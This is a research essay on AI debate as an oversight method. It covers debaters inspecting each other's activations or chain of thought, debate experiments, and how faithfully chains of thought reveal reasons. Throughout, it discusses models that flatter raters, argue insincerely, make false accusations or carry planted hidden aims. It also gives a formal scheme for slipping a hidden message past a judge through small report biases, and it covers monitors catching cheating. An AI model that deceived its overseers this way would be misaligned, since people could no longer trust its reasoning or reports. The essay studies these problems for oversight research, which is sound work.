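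The oldest of these ideas gives access only to the opponent. In one variant of the original 2018 design, each debater would receive the other's activations from earlier turns. The designers expected this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. In the contractor example, Bob would know that Alice was flattering the rater and could choose his questions accordingly. He would still have to defeat her with arguments about the builders, because the judge couldn't see her activations. The designers also specified that training should treat the shared activations as fixed, because Alice might otherwise learn to adjust her thoughts to influence Bob's next move.

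If only the judge can read a debater's internal reasoning, nobody has to trust the opponent's choice of passage, but the judge may have far too much to read. In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, a 2022 podcast interview, Irving told Filan that a model might base an answer on 100 terabytes of data. The full reason for the answer would then be enormous, and a person would need to see the part most likely to affect whether they agreed. An opponent who can read the material has an incentive to find that part.

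When both sides have access to the model's reasoning, the opponent can search it and point the judge to what it finds, which the judge then checks. The opponent may quote a line that looks bad by itself and leave out the next one, in which the model decides to ignore the rater's preference. The model therefore also needs to be able to show the judge parts of its own reasoning, so that it can respond by pointing to the omitted line.

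Activations may contain information that never appears in the text. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* cites evidence that, about halfway through its computation, a language model has added facts stored in its weights to its representation of a person or thing in the prompt. The later layers use only some of this information to produce the next word. When the model writes A's name, its middle layers might therefore represent things about A that it never mentions. An opponent would have more to find, but much of it may have had no effect on the recommendation.

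Weights are less useful than activations in a debate between two copies of a model. The copies have different activations because each is processing different text, but they have the same weights. If Alice finds a tendency to flatter in Bob's weights, she has also found it in her own, so the judge has no reason to prefer her. Someone deciding whether to use the model at all would still want to know about that tendency, so a developer might inspect the weights outside the debate and leave the debaters to argue about what happened on a particular occasion.

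### A debater that doesn't believe its own side

In Hubinger's scheme, the second debater, Bob, has to defend the second-most probable answer. If the first debater, Alice, chooses the answer they both think is right, Bob must argue for one he thinks is wrong. Anyone inspecting his internal states will find him trying to persuade the judge of something he doesn't believe, which looks like deception even though the rules require it. Hubinger says it is unclear what condition could rule out deceptive alignment and still allow this behavior.

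A judge who treated every such finding as decisive would lose most of the benefit of debate. Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, and to rule against a debater if they had compelling evidence that it had misled them. That rule makes sense when the evidence comes from the arguments, but with internal access, Alice could win almost every time by showing that Bob doubts his own side.

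Suppose the model is right about which builder is better 70% of the time, and Bob always has to defend the builder the model thinks is worse. A judge who always rules against the insincere debater will also be right 70% of the time, and could have just asked the model instead of holding a debate. In the other 30% of cases, Bob is defending the better builder while believing that builder is worse, so reading Bob's thoughts would lead the judge to reject a correct argument. Bob would also have little reason to learn to find good objections, since he would lose however good they were.

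Hubinger tentatively proposes per-episode myopia, meaning that a debater cares only about the current debate. A myopic Bob can still argue for an answer he doesn't believe, so the inspector would ignore his doubts about his side and look for signs that he was planning for something after the debate. Hubinger thinks this condition may be difficult to enforce. It would also miss the fault in the contractor example, because a model can flatter a rater without planning beyond the next rating.

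If both debaters choose their side, as in the original game, neither is told to argue insincerely. A debater might still choose an answer because it expects the judge to like it, but that would be its own choice. Evidence that it didn't believe its answer would then reveal much more about what it was trying to do.

The drawback is that the judge may never hear the other side. Two copies of a model will often make the same choice for the same bad reason. For example, if both have read the rater's messages, both may recommend A. Barnes and colleagues also told judges to accept as true any claim that both debaters agreed on, and under that rule a shared mistake would go unchallenged.

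Another option is to inspect only the debater that gave the original answer. Its opponent would then act like a defence lawyer, and the judge would not consider whether the opponent believed its own case. This suits users, who mostly want to know whether they can rely on the original answer. In the contractor example, Bob could argue for B, and Alice could not use his doubts against him.

This would leave Bob free to misrepresent what he found in Alice. He might present a line in her chain of thought as proof of flattery while knowing it was harmless. The rules could let Alice inspect his reasoning about the pointer while protecting his reasoning about which builder is better. Bob could then argue for B without believing in it, but he would have to believe what he told the judge about Alice's thoughts. The two kinds of reasoning might be hard to separate, especially in activations.

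Inspecting one role also leaves open how training affects the model's behaviour in each role. The same model plays both, so half of its training may consist of arguing for things it doesn't believe. It might learn to do this only in the second role, or the habit might spread to its opening answers. Only inspecting the opening answers would show which had happened.

### Finding deception to practise on

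Debaters also need practice at inspecting each other. Hubinger says they have to learn that examining another model is a way to win, how to do it, and which kinds of bad behaviour to look for. Training can reward a debater for exposing deception only if there is deception to expose, but the training is meant to avoid producing deceptive models.

If the model never deceives, an honest inspector finds nothing and gets no reward, but a dishonest one may do better by inventing a finding. If the judge can't tell invented findings from real ones, training will reward convincing accusations, and the debaters will learn to make them against honest opponents.

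Practice is much easier when bad behaviour is visible in what a model says. Irving told Filan that he and his colleagues at DeepMind had used the language model Gopher to attack itself. The attacker wrote something like a million questions, the target answered them, and an automatic classifier picked out answers with, for instance, toxic language. The team also trained the attacker using the classifier's verdicts as the reward. Irving said that failures weren't hard to find and that the method worked on the first try. A fair number of false alarms was acceptable because people could check what the classifier flagged.

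Irving called this a very primitive example of the self-play in debate. But the attacker could learn from its successes because the classifier could detect bad answers. A deceptive answer may look just like an honest one, in which case neither the classifier nor the people checking its results could determine whether the attacker had succeeded.

Developers could get around this by building models with known faults. Since 2025, auditing researchers have trained models to pursue hidden aims and tested whether someone who doesn't know the aim can discover it. For the contractor example, developers might train a model to recommend whichever builder the rater likes and not disclose the reason. They could then reward a debater for finding the reason in the model's activations. They could also include models without the fault and penalise the debater for false accusations.

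This would help with all three things Hubinger says a debater must learn. Developers would have to make deceptive models on purpose, but they could keep these small and give them aims that would do little harm. The harder problem is whether the skill would carry over to real debates. A planted aim comes from training examples chosen to instil it, and these may leave traces that an aim acquired by accident would lack. A debater might learn to find those traces rather than the aim itself. It would also have practised on models with different weights from its own, but in a real debate it would have to recognise a fault it shared with its opponent.

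The debates could also supply more practice. Before assigning sides, developers could ask the model which builder it prefers. If it prefers A and they tell Bob to argue for B, they know he is defending an answer he doesn't believe. Alice could use many such cases to learn what activations look like when a debater says something it doesn't believe. However, Bob was explicitly told to argue for B, so she might learn only to detect that instruction.

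Hubinger says the problem is especially tricky if the only condition to enforce is that a model not be deceptive. Checking for myopia might be easier. Developers could train a model that openly gives up one debate to gain an advantage in the next, and use it to show debaters what planning beyond a debate looks like. That model would violate myopia without deceiving anyone. However, the debaters would still have to recognise such planning in a model that was trying to conceal it.

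### Has anyone tried it?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether letting debaters inspect each other's internal reasoning helps the judge. Even for ordinary debate, Irving told Filan in 2022 that his team had worked on parts of the system but had not yet implemented long debates with several rounds.

Filan and Irving also discussed a simpler test of part of the idea. GopherCite, another DeepMind system, answered a question and quoted a web page in support. Filan worried that training would reward the system for choosing the quotation that sounded best. Irving replied that interpretability could show where the system had actually got its information, which is separate from whether the quotation supports the answer. Filan suggested checking which parts of the page had most influenced the model and comparing them with the passage it quoted. Irving said his team hadn't done this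 because interpretability work on language models was at an early stage and he didn't want to combine too many unfinished pieces at once.

In later experiments, debaters could read a story that the judge hadn't read, but they couldn't read each other's reasoning. Bowman describes this work, done in 2023 at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. The debaters argued about the story and could show the judge short excerpts. Like a pointer, an excerpt refers the judge to genuine text, but it is evidence about the story and doesn't show why a debater gave its answer.

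*Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* is technically closer, since it describes a way for one language model to pass activations to another. Its purpose is efficient communication between models, whereas a debater would need to find a part of the activations that matters and explain it to a person.

The debaters could also dispute that explanation. *Research agenda interpretive debate* proposes using debate for questions with no known right answer, such as what motivates a model. One reason for caution is that two teams can run the same experiment with steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and get opposite results. Bob could therefore show the judge a genuine experimental result about Alice's motives, and Alice could reply with another that supports the opposite conclusion.

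A first experiment on debate with internal access could avoid this difficulty by using models with planted faults. One group of judges would read ordinary debates about why a model had recommended builder A, and another would read debates in which the opponent could also point to the model's chain of thought or activations. The model would have a planted tendency to flatter in only some of the debates. The experimenters would know which ones, so they could count how many flattering models the pointers helped judges identify and how many honest models the pointers led them to misjudge as flattering.

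## What do judges do with evidence they know to be real?

Until someone runs an experiment of that kind, the closest evidence comes from the debates in which only the debaters can read the story. A program confirms that each passage they quote appears in the story, so a debater can't make up a quotation.

The program confirms very little, though. Suppose a debater claims that a character called Marta trusts her captain, and quotes the sentence "Marta smiled at him". The judge now knows that the sentence is in the story, but not whether the smile was sincere, or whether Marta is holding a knife behind her back in the next sentence. To find out, the judge needs somebody else to quote that next sentence.

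### Debates about a hidden story

Early experiments with debates of one or two turns did not improve judges' accuracy on questions about stories. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues got a better result with longer debates and skilled debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, to debate and judge questions about science fiction stories averaging about 28,000 characters. Most readers given 45 seconds with a story got its question wrong, while every reader given unlimited time got it right.

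One debater defended the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one. In each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, so a round revealed at most about 1.8% of the story. The system highlighted the quotations in yellow and listed them beside the debate in the order they appeared in the story.

After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer and then either stopped or paid a small penalty to hear more. The judge's score was

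log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops scores −1. A judge who ends up giving the correct answer only a 5% chance scores below −4, so confident mistakes are expensive.

For comparison, other judges took part in consultancies, in which they questioned a single adviser who defended the correct answer half of the time and the wrong one otherwise. The adviser had twice as much space per turn as a debater, so the judge could read as much argument and quotation as in a debate. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The researchers estimated the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key.

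Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as the debaters. A program marked quotations as verified if they exactly matched the story and unverified if they didn't, and the researchers told judges to trust only the verified ones. For the main results, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one it rated most persuasive. The 21 human judges, who had passed a test phase, worked on sets of 153 and 47 questions. Language models judged sets of 400 and 291.

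The table puts the two experiments together.

| Who debated and who judged | Judge with no help | Judge with one adviser | Judge with a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People debating, people judging (2023) | – | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 debating, people judging (2023) | – | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo debating, people judging (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo debating, language models judging (2024) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

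In three of the four rows, a second debater made judges more accurate, by 10 points when people judged and by 22 when models did. The exception is GPT-4 in 2023, where the gap, measured over 87 debates and 76 consultancies, is small enough to be chance. GPT-4 was a poor debater and got little use out of the quotation tool because it had trouble finding the right passages. It quoted less than half as much new text as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

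### More quotation and worse verdicts

In the 2023 experiment, the judges who saw more of the story's actual text did worse. Human advisers revealed 5.8% of a story on average, while pairs of human debaters revealed 3.5%. Michael and his colleagues suggest that an adviser has to quote heavily because the judge has no reason to believe the adviser's unsupported claims. In a debate, a claim becomes somewhat more credible when the opponent can't refute it.

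When a human adviser defended the wrong answer, the judge accepted it 40% of the time, even though all the quotations were genuine. Judges with a human adviser scored −1.24 on average, compared with −0.89 for judges of human debates. Because scores included a penalty for length, the judges with an adviser would have scored higher by tossing a coin at the start.

The researchers recorded the causes of every wrong verdict, sometimes several for one case. In 52% of the mistakes with an adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In debates, the honest debater hadn't used an important passage in 46% of the mistakes, and the judge had missed a clear argument in 38%. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round and so had heard no replies, since the debaters wrote their opening statements simultaneously. Each set of percentages comes from only about 25 mistakes,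 so the exact figures matter less than the difference between the two setups.

Seeing real evidence also made judges overconfident. When judges of human debates were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time.

Khan and colleagues varied how persuasive their models were, for instance by changing how many versions of an argument a second model could choose from. Judges became less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did. The extra skill helped the debater with the correct answer more than the one with the wrong answer, probably because the correct side has better passages to find. Carro and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Arnesen, Rein and Michael in which training debaters through self-play improved judges' accuracy.

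### When the judge can already see the evidence

In these debates the debaters had evidence that the judge lacked, so debate may have helped mainly by giving the judge some of it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine sets of 128 questions. In three sets, the debaters could read and quote an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, so the debaters' only possible advantage was greater capability. One set of very difficult questions appeared in both groups.

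The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones. Judges who could not see the article did better with a debate than without one, but no better than judges who read the article. On the other questions, judges did only slightly better with a debate than alone, or no better. Judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser on all the tasks, but Kenton and his colleagues call that a weak comparison because their adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. They also suspect that the judges' training prepared them to answer questions, not to assess debates.

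In a variant, the adviser chose which answer to defend. This is closer to how people use AI systems, which usually give the answer they rate best and are sometimes mistaken. Judges believed the adviser as readily when its choice was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent challenged the chosen answer, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices and a little worse at accepting right ones.

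In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, a copy of that model said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They compared this with the same judge hearing only the proposer. They measured accuracy with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge handles correct and incorrect answers, so a judge who approves everything scores badly.

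| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

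In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, a critic might name an input on which a program fails, and the judge would work through that input. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without testing it. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of the cases reviewed. With a critic, the figure was 16% to 31%, so the judge seems to have relied on the critic instead of doing its own checking.

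Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings. They also found that replies added nothing. In the successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether or not they saw anything after the opening statements. By contrast, the human judges of 2023 made a quarter of their mistakes in debates they ended after one round. A judge who can't read the story can learn what a quotation leaves out only from the replies, whereas one who can trace through a program doesn't need the proposer's answer to an objection.

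The human judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues had neither a hidden text nor verified quotations, and debate still helped them. Of 92 judges, 19 moved from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 moved the other way. Among 80 judges who had a single adviser instead, 16 moved to the right statement and 18 moved away from it. Yet the average confidence of judges with an adviser rose considerably, from 57 to 73 out of 100.

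Debate sometimes made language models in the same experiment less accurate. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after it read debates. Carro and colleagues think debate may help most when it gives judges information they lack. The people knew little about the topics, while the models' training data probably included the relevant facts.

### When a few fact checks made judges worse

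A judge who doubts a debater could request a fact check. An informal experiment from 2026 tested this with descriptions of three invented continents and 106 questions about them. Two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B debated each question three times, one arguing honestly and the other dishonestly. The judge, either another copy or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, couldn't read the descriptions. It could have a further model check whether the text supported a statement made in the debate, and that model returned yes, no or not addressed.

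The table shows how often the dishonest debater won, out of 318 debates in each case.

| Checks allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger judge | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Smaller judge | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

With two checks, the larger judge was wrong in 30 debates, compared with 6 when it could check nothing. When the experimenter allowed it 20 checks in a subset of 39 debates, it made no mistakes.

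The experimenter read the debates that a judge had got right without checks and wrong with them. The larger judge usually went wrong because the checking model gave it a bad reply. In one case, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a fine "without dispute". The text reported the payment and mentioned no dispute, but the checking model answered no, which made an honest debater look like a liar.

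In about 80% of its new mistakes, the smaller judge picked a statement by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant to the question. When the check confirmed the statement, the judge concluded that the dishonest side had the better case.

This was a small test with old models, and a better checking model would prevent many errors of the first kind. Errors of the second kind can occur even when the check is correct. The smaller judge received true information and gave it too much weight, as a person might.

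### Choosing among true statements

A debater who can't lie can still choose what to show. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, argue that a debater can use this freedom to pursue its own aim while still winning honestly. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and many facts would prove that it is. A debater who wants the judge to blame neglected maintenance can present the facts that suggest neglect, such as rust and missed inspections, and leave out a design flaw. The verdict is correct and every statement is true, so checking the verdict or the individual facts doesn't reveal the slant.

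They prove a version of this for a formal debate about a long computation with random steps. At each step, one debater reports the probability that the next bit will be 1. The opponent can dispute a report, and the judge then tests it by taking samples. Samples are never exact, so the rules have to tolerate small errors, and a debater can hide a message in them. Suppose the debater knows the answer to some other question, written as Q = +1 for yes and Q = −1 for no. It makes an honest estimate at each step and then reports

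estimate + Δ × Q,

where Δ is a small number. The reports all lean slightly upwards if the answer is yes and slightly downwards if it is no.

If Δ is less than 1/(16d), the debater wins almost as often as it would by reporting honestly. Here d is at least 150 and is larger when small errors affect the final result more. After T steps, the amount the record reveals about Q is at least proportional to Δ²T, until it reveals the answer completely. This happens for the same reason that a coin's small bias Δ becomes clear only after roughly 1/Δ² tosses.

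In this model the effect is very slow. With d at 150, Δ has to be below 1/2,400, so the message would take millions of steps to become clear. The theorem also concerns how much an observer could learn from the record while the verdict stays correct, so it doesn't show a judge reaching a wrong verdict or believing something false. A debater choosing facts in ordinary language has far more freedom than one adjusting probabilities, and Holland and colleagues point to other recent work in which language models manipulated beliefs without direct falsehoods. Their paper doesn't measure how far selection could sway a human judge.

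One proposal is to let the opponent dispute the average error over many steps as well as a single report. Honest errors mostly cancel out, so a longer run of steps exposes a smaller consistent bias, but the judge has to do more checking. The equivalent in an ordinary debate would be to let a debater object that its opponent's quotations, though accurate, all favour one explanation.

### From quotations to thoughts

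A judge deciding why the model recommended builder A is in much the same position as someone who hasn't read the story, so these experiments suggest that excerpts of the model's reasoning could help a lot. The excerpts would probably help less in deciding which builder is better, because the debaters can already cite references and complaints.

The experiments also support letting Alice quote her own reasoning in reply. If only Bob could quote from it, he would be in the same position as the single adviser, whose genuine quotations misled judges 40% of the time when he defended the wrong answer. Alice's replies would probably matter more than the proposer's replies did in the code experiment, because a judge can't test a claim about her reasoning as easily as a claim about a program.

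Some judges would still give a true excerpt too much weight. If a program confirmed that Alice had noted the rater's preference, a judge might take this as proof of flattery, much as the smaller Llama judge was swayed by confirmed but irrelevant statements. If a language model replaces the human judge, developers would need to check beforehand whether it tests such accusations or just repeats them.

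The comparison with quotations fails in several ways, most importantly because a quoted sentence is already in the judge's language. A program can verify it by matching it against the source text, and the judge can read it unaided. This would also work for a chain of thought, since a program could confirm that Alice wrote a certain line at a certain point. Activations contain no sentence to match, so Bob would have to run a decoder, a model or procedure that turns activations into words. The program could confirm only that the decoder had produced those words. Separate tests would be needed to check whether they describe what Alice was computing.

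The researchers also used questions about the stories that every careful reader had answered the same way, so a dispute over Marta's smile would have had a settled answer. There are no such agreed answers about a model's motives, and two careful readers might disagree about a line of its reasoning even after reading everything around it. The stories' writers had no stake in the debates, whereas Alice writes her own chain of thought and might write it differently if she expected Bob to quote it.

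The amount of material to search also matters. In almost half of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest human debater failed to use an important passage, despite being able to read the whole story. An opponent searching a much longer chain of thought, or activations, would probably miss more.

In both experiments from 2024, the debaters wrote private notes before each argument, and the judges saw only the arguments. Those notes are some of the material needed for a direct test. But showing them to judges would not test pointers fairly, because a debater told to defend the wrong answer might reveal in its notes that it didn't believe its own side.

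## What does a judge gain from reading the written chain of thought?

The simplest form of internal access is to let the judge read what a debater writes for itself before it speaks. The judge needs no decoder to read this text, but debate experiments have usually kept it private.

The private text in these experiments is mostly about how to win. Khan and colleagues told their debaters to plan an argument for a given position, list the biggest flaws in the opponent's case and pick the best quotations. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) has models argue over whether a factual claim is true, and its advice to them on how to think includes answering the judge's questions in whatever way most helps their side.

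A judge would learn different things from a debater's plan for its speech and from the reasoning that led to its answer. In the contractor example, the reasoning behind Alice's answer might include the line about the rater's preference, which would help the judge work out why she chose A. Her plan for the speech might include a note that Bob hasn't mentioned a leaking roof at A's last job, so she should keep talking about references. The judge could then ask about the roof. But the plan would reveal little about why she chose A, and it would look calculating even if A were the better builder, because anyone planning a speech chooses what to stress.

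When the rules assign the sides, there may be no reasoning behind an answer to show a judge, because the debater didn't have to work out its own answer. Experiments that let a debater choose its side are better suited to testing whether seeing the reasoning helps. In one variant tested by Kenton and colleagues, a debater defends the answer that the same model gives to a direct question. Elasky and colleagues had the proposer solve each problem before arguing for its solution. An experimenter could show judges the reasoning produced before the debate. For now, the evidence comes from studies in which a person or a model reads the reasoning of a single system.

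### Spotting wrong answers

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had language models judge answers with and without the reasoning that led to them. In one test, each judge had to accept or reject answers to 500 factual questions from Qwen3-8B, a small model that got only 23.2% right. The table converts the published results into error rates for wrong and right answers.

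| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Right answers rejected, answer only | Right answers rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 74% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The reasoning persuaded the weaker judges but made the stronger ones suspicious. After reading it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught most of the wrong answers it had previously accepted, but it also rejected many more right answers than before. Its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0% because most of the answers were wrong. If three-quarters of the answers had been right, and its error rates on right and wrong answers had stayed the same, its accuracy would have fallen from about 86% to 65%.

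In debate, the judge is usually weaker than the debaters. Tu and his colleagues also showed judges reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.1, a much stronger model than Qwen3-8B, and every judge became more willing to accept the answers. They suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible even when the answer is wrong.

The judges also reacted to how smoothly the reasoning read. When the researchers added four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, to the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, even though the answers hadn't changed. The judges in these tests had to give a verdict without reasoning first, so they might do better if they could work through the text.

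A judge who finds a mistake in the reasoning can't conclude that the answer is wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models trained on worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, for which a program could check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. Other models, trained on solutions with some of the words in scrambled order, were nearly as accurate, although none of their written reasoning passed the check.

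People also seem to gain less from reading the reasoning than one might hope. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge an AI's answers to very hard science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group had 25 participants, and each participant saw eight problems.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
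|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants who saw the reasoning accepted more right answers but were no better or worse at catching wrong ones. This supports a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The groups were also small enough that many of these differences could be due to chance.

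Arguments on both sides helped participants most in rejecting wrong answers, which fits what Elasky and colleagues found with model judges. In their three successful pairings, adding a critic reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and barely changed how often they rejected right ones. A judge who reads a debater's reasoning may therefore still need an opponent to point out its flaws.

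### Can people follow the reasoning?

People are good at finding a plain mistake in a short piece of reasoning. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted errors in solutions by GPT-5 and asked 50 participants to find them. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, participants found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported an error in 7.7% of correct solutions. When the format gave the answer first, those figures were 60.0% and 12.5%.

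More structure didn't always help. Participants most often said that a format that split the problem into smaller questions was best for locating errors. With this format, they located 90.5% of the errors, but they also saw errors in 20.8% of the correct solutions. Laying out debaters' reasoning this way might expose honest debaters to more false accusations.

The solutions in that experiment averaged about four steps, whereas a reasoning model may write hundreds of lines. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports that people found the raw reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, harder to understand than summaries of it or explanations written afterwards. A judge might therefore prefer a summary, but its writer could leave out an important line.

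An explanation can also seem helpful without describing how the model reached its answer. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 produced the answers, and a different model wrote arguments for them. In 83.0% of cases, participants said these arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's own reasoning. This is a problem for a judge trying to tell a debater's actual reason from a good argument made up afterwards.

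Even when people read the original reasoning, they may misjudge which parts of it mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this by deleting one sentence of a model's reasoning at a time and having the model continue from there. They counted a later sentence as dependent on the deleted one if its meaning changed. They then showed 80 people a later sentence and four earlier ones, only one of which had affected it. Participants identified that one 29% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing.

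One question was about a runner who does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. In its reasoning, the model stated the distance and later wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting the earlier statement made no difference to the later sentence, though a reader might expect it to matter. The model could still find the distance in the original question. Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did change what the model wrote next, even though that remark contained no information about the sprints.

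This matters when Bob points to the line about the rater's preference. The judge can easily imagine how that line led to the recommendation, but it might have had no effect, and a different, harmless-looking line might have been the cause. The test used easy arithmetic problems and asked about individual sentences, so people may do better at spotting a motive that runs through a whole chain of thought. Still, Bob's case would be stronger if he could show that deleting the line changes the recommendation.

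### Detecting an influence on the answer

The written reasoning is much more useful when the question is why a model gave an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares monitors, which are models that answer questions about what another model did. Each monitor sees only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or everything.

In some tests, the task includes a hint, and the monitor must judge whether the hint affected the answer. In others, the monitor must identify the steps the model took to solve a problem, or decide whether the model cheated on a programming task. To score well, a monitor must both catch real cases and avoid false alarms, so one that flags everything gets no credit. Monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions and answers, and they generally did better when the chain of thought was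 longer.

*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) gives an example of what an overseer can miss by reading only the answer. The researchers pressured the model Qwen3-32B to abandon correct answers. When the model first gave in, its reasoning had still settled on the correct answer in 50.7% of cases (plus or minus roughly 12 points). To measure this, they had the same model read the reasoning in a separate run, without the question or the correct answer, and name the option the reasoning ended on.

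A judge with access to the debaters' reasoning could tell when a debater had conceded a point that it still thought was right. Without it, the judge would see only the final answers and think the debater had changed its mind. Access to the reasoning would therefore help an honest debater whose opponent was more aggressive than accurate.

### How often is the real reason missing?

The monitors in these tests can find a reason only if the model writes it down. Researchers usually measure how often models do this by planting a cue, such as a remark that favours option B, in a multiple-choice question. They ask the question with and without the cue. If the model chooses B only when the cue is there, the cue probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention that. Palod and colleagues cite work showing that models often leave this out, including Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning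 models don't always say what they think*.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether models describe the influence of a cue that affected their answer. DeepSeek-R1 did so 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without training in long reasoning. Training a model to reason therefore seems to make its text much more informative, but R1 still left out the influence in about four cases out of ten.

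To apply those rates to the contractor example, suppose half of Alice's recommendations are flattery, and that she never mentions the rater's preference when she isn't flattering. If she mentions it in 59% of the flattering cases, a judge who finds no mention should lower the estimated chance of flattery from 50% to about 29%. If she mentions it in only 7%, the estimate should fall only to 48%. Finding a mention would be strong evidence of flattery in either case, although a real model might also mention a preference and then ignore it.

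How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints it received but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A judge reading its reasoning would therefore miss almost all the hints that helped produce its answers. An average faithfulness score could badly mislead a judge about a particular case.

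Models also leave out reasons when nobody has planted a cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests whether models give the same answer to two contradictory questions and justify it differently each time. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter. Each justification could look reasonable by itself, so a judge would need to see both to notice that something other than the stated reasons was producing the yes. Reasoning models did better on this test too, but weren't entirely faithful.

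What a model writes in its reasoning can strongly affect its answer, even though other influences may never appear in the writing. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting sentences into a model's reasoning to steer it away from an item it almost always includes in its answer. The insertion reduced the share of answers containing that item from over 99% to below 15% for two Qwen models and to between about 26% and 44% for DeepSeek-R1.

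### Must hard reasoning appear in the text?

Korbak and his colleagues' point about working memory suggests a way to tell which influences will appear in the chain of thought. A standard language model produces each word by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers. If a calculation needs more successive steps than those layers can perform, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. When reasoning is too hard to do without text, at least part of it should therefore appear in the chain of thought.

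The cue tests don't contradict this argument, because following a cue is easy. A model can notice that a remark favours option B without writing anything down, and the same is true of the rater's preference in the contractor example. But if Alice had to invent a set of false references and keep them consistent through a long debate, she might need to plan in writing.

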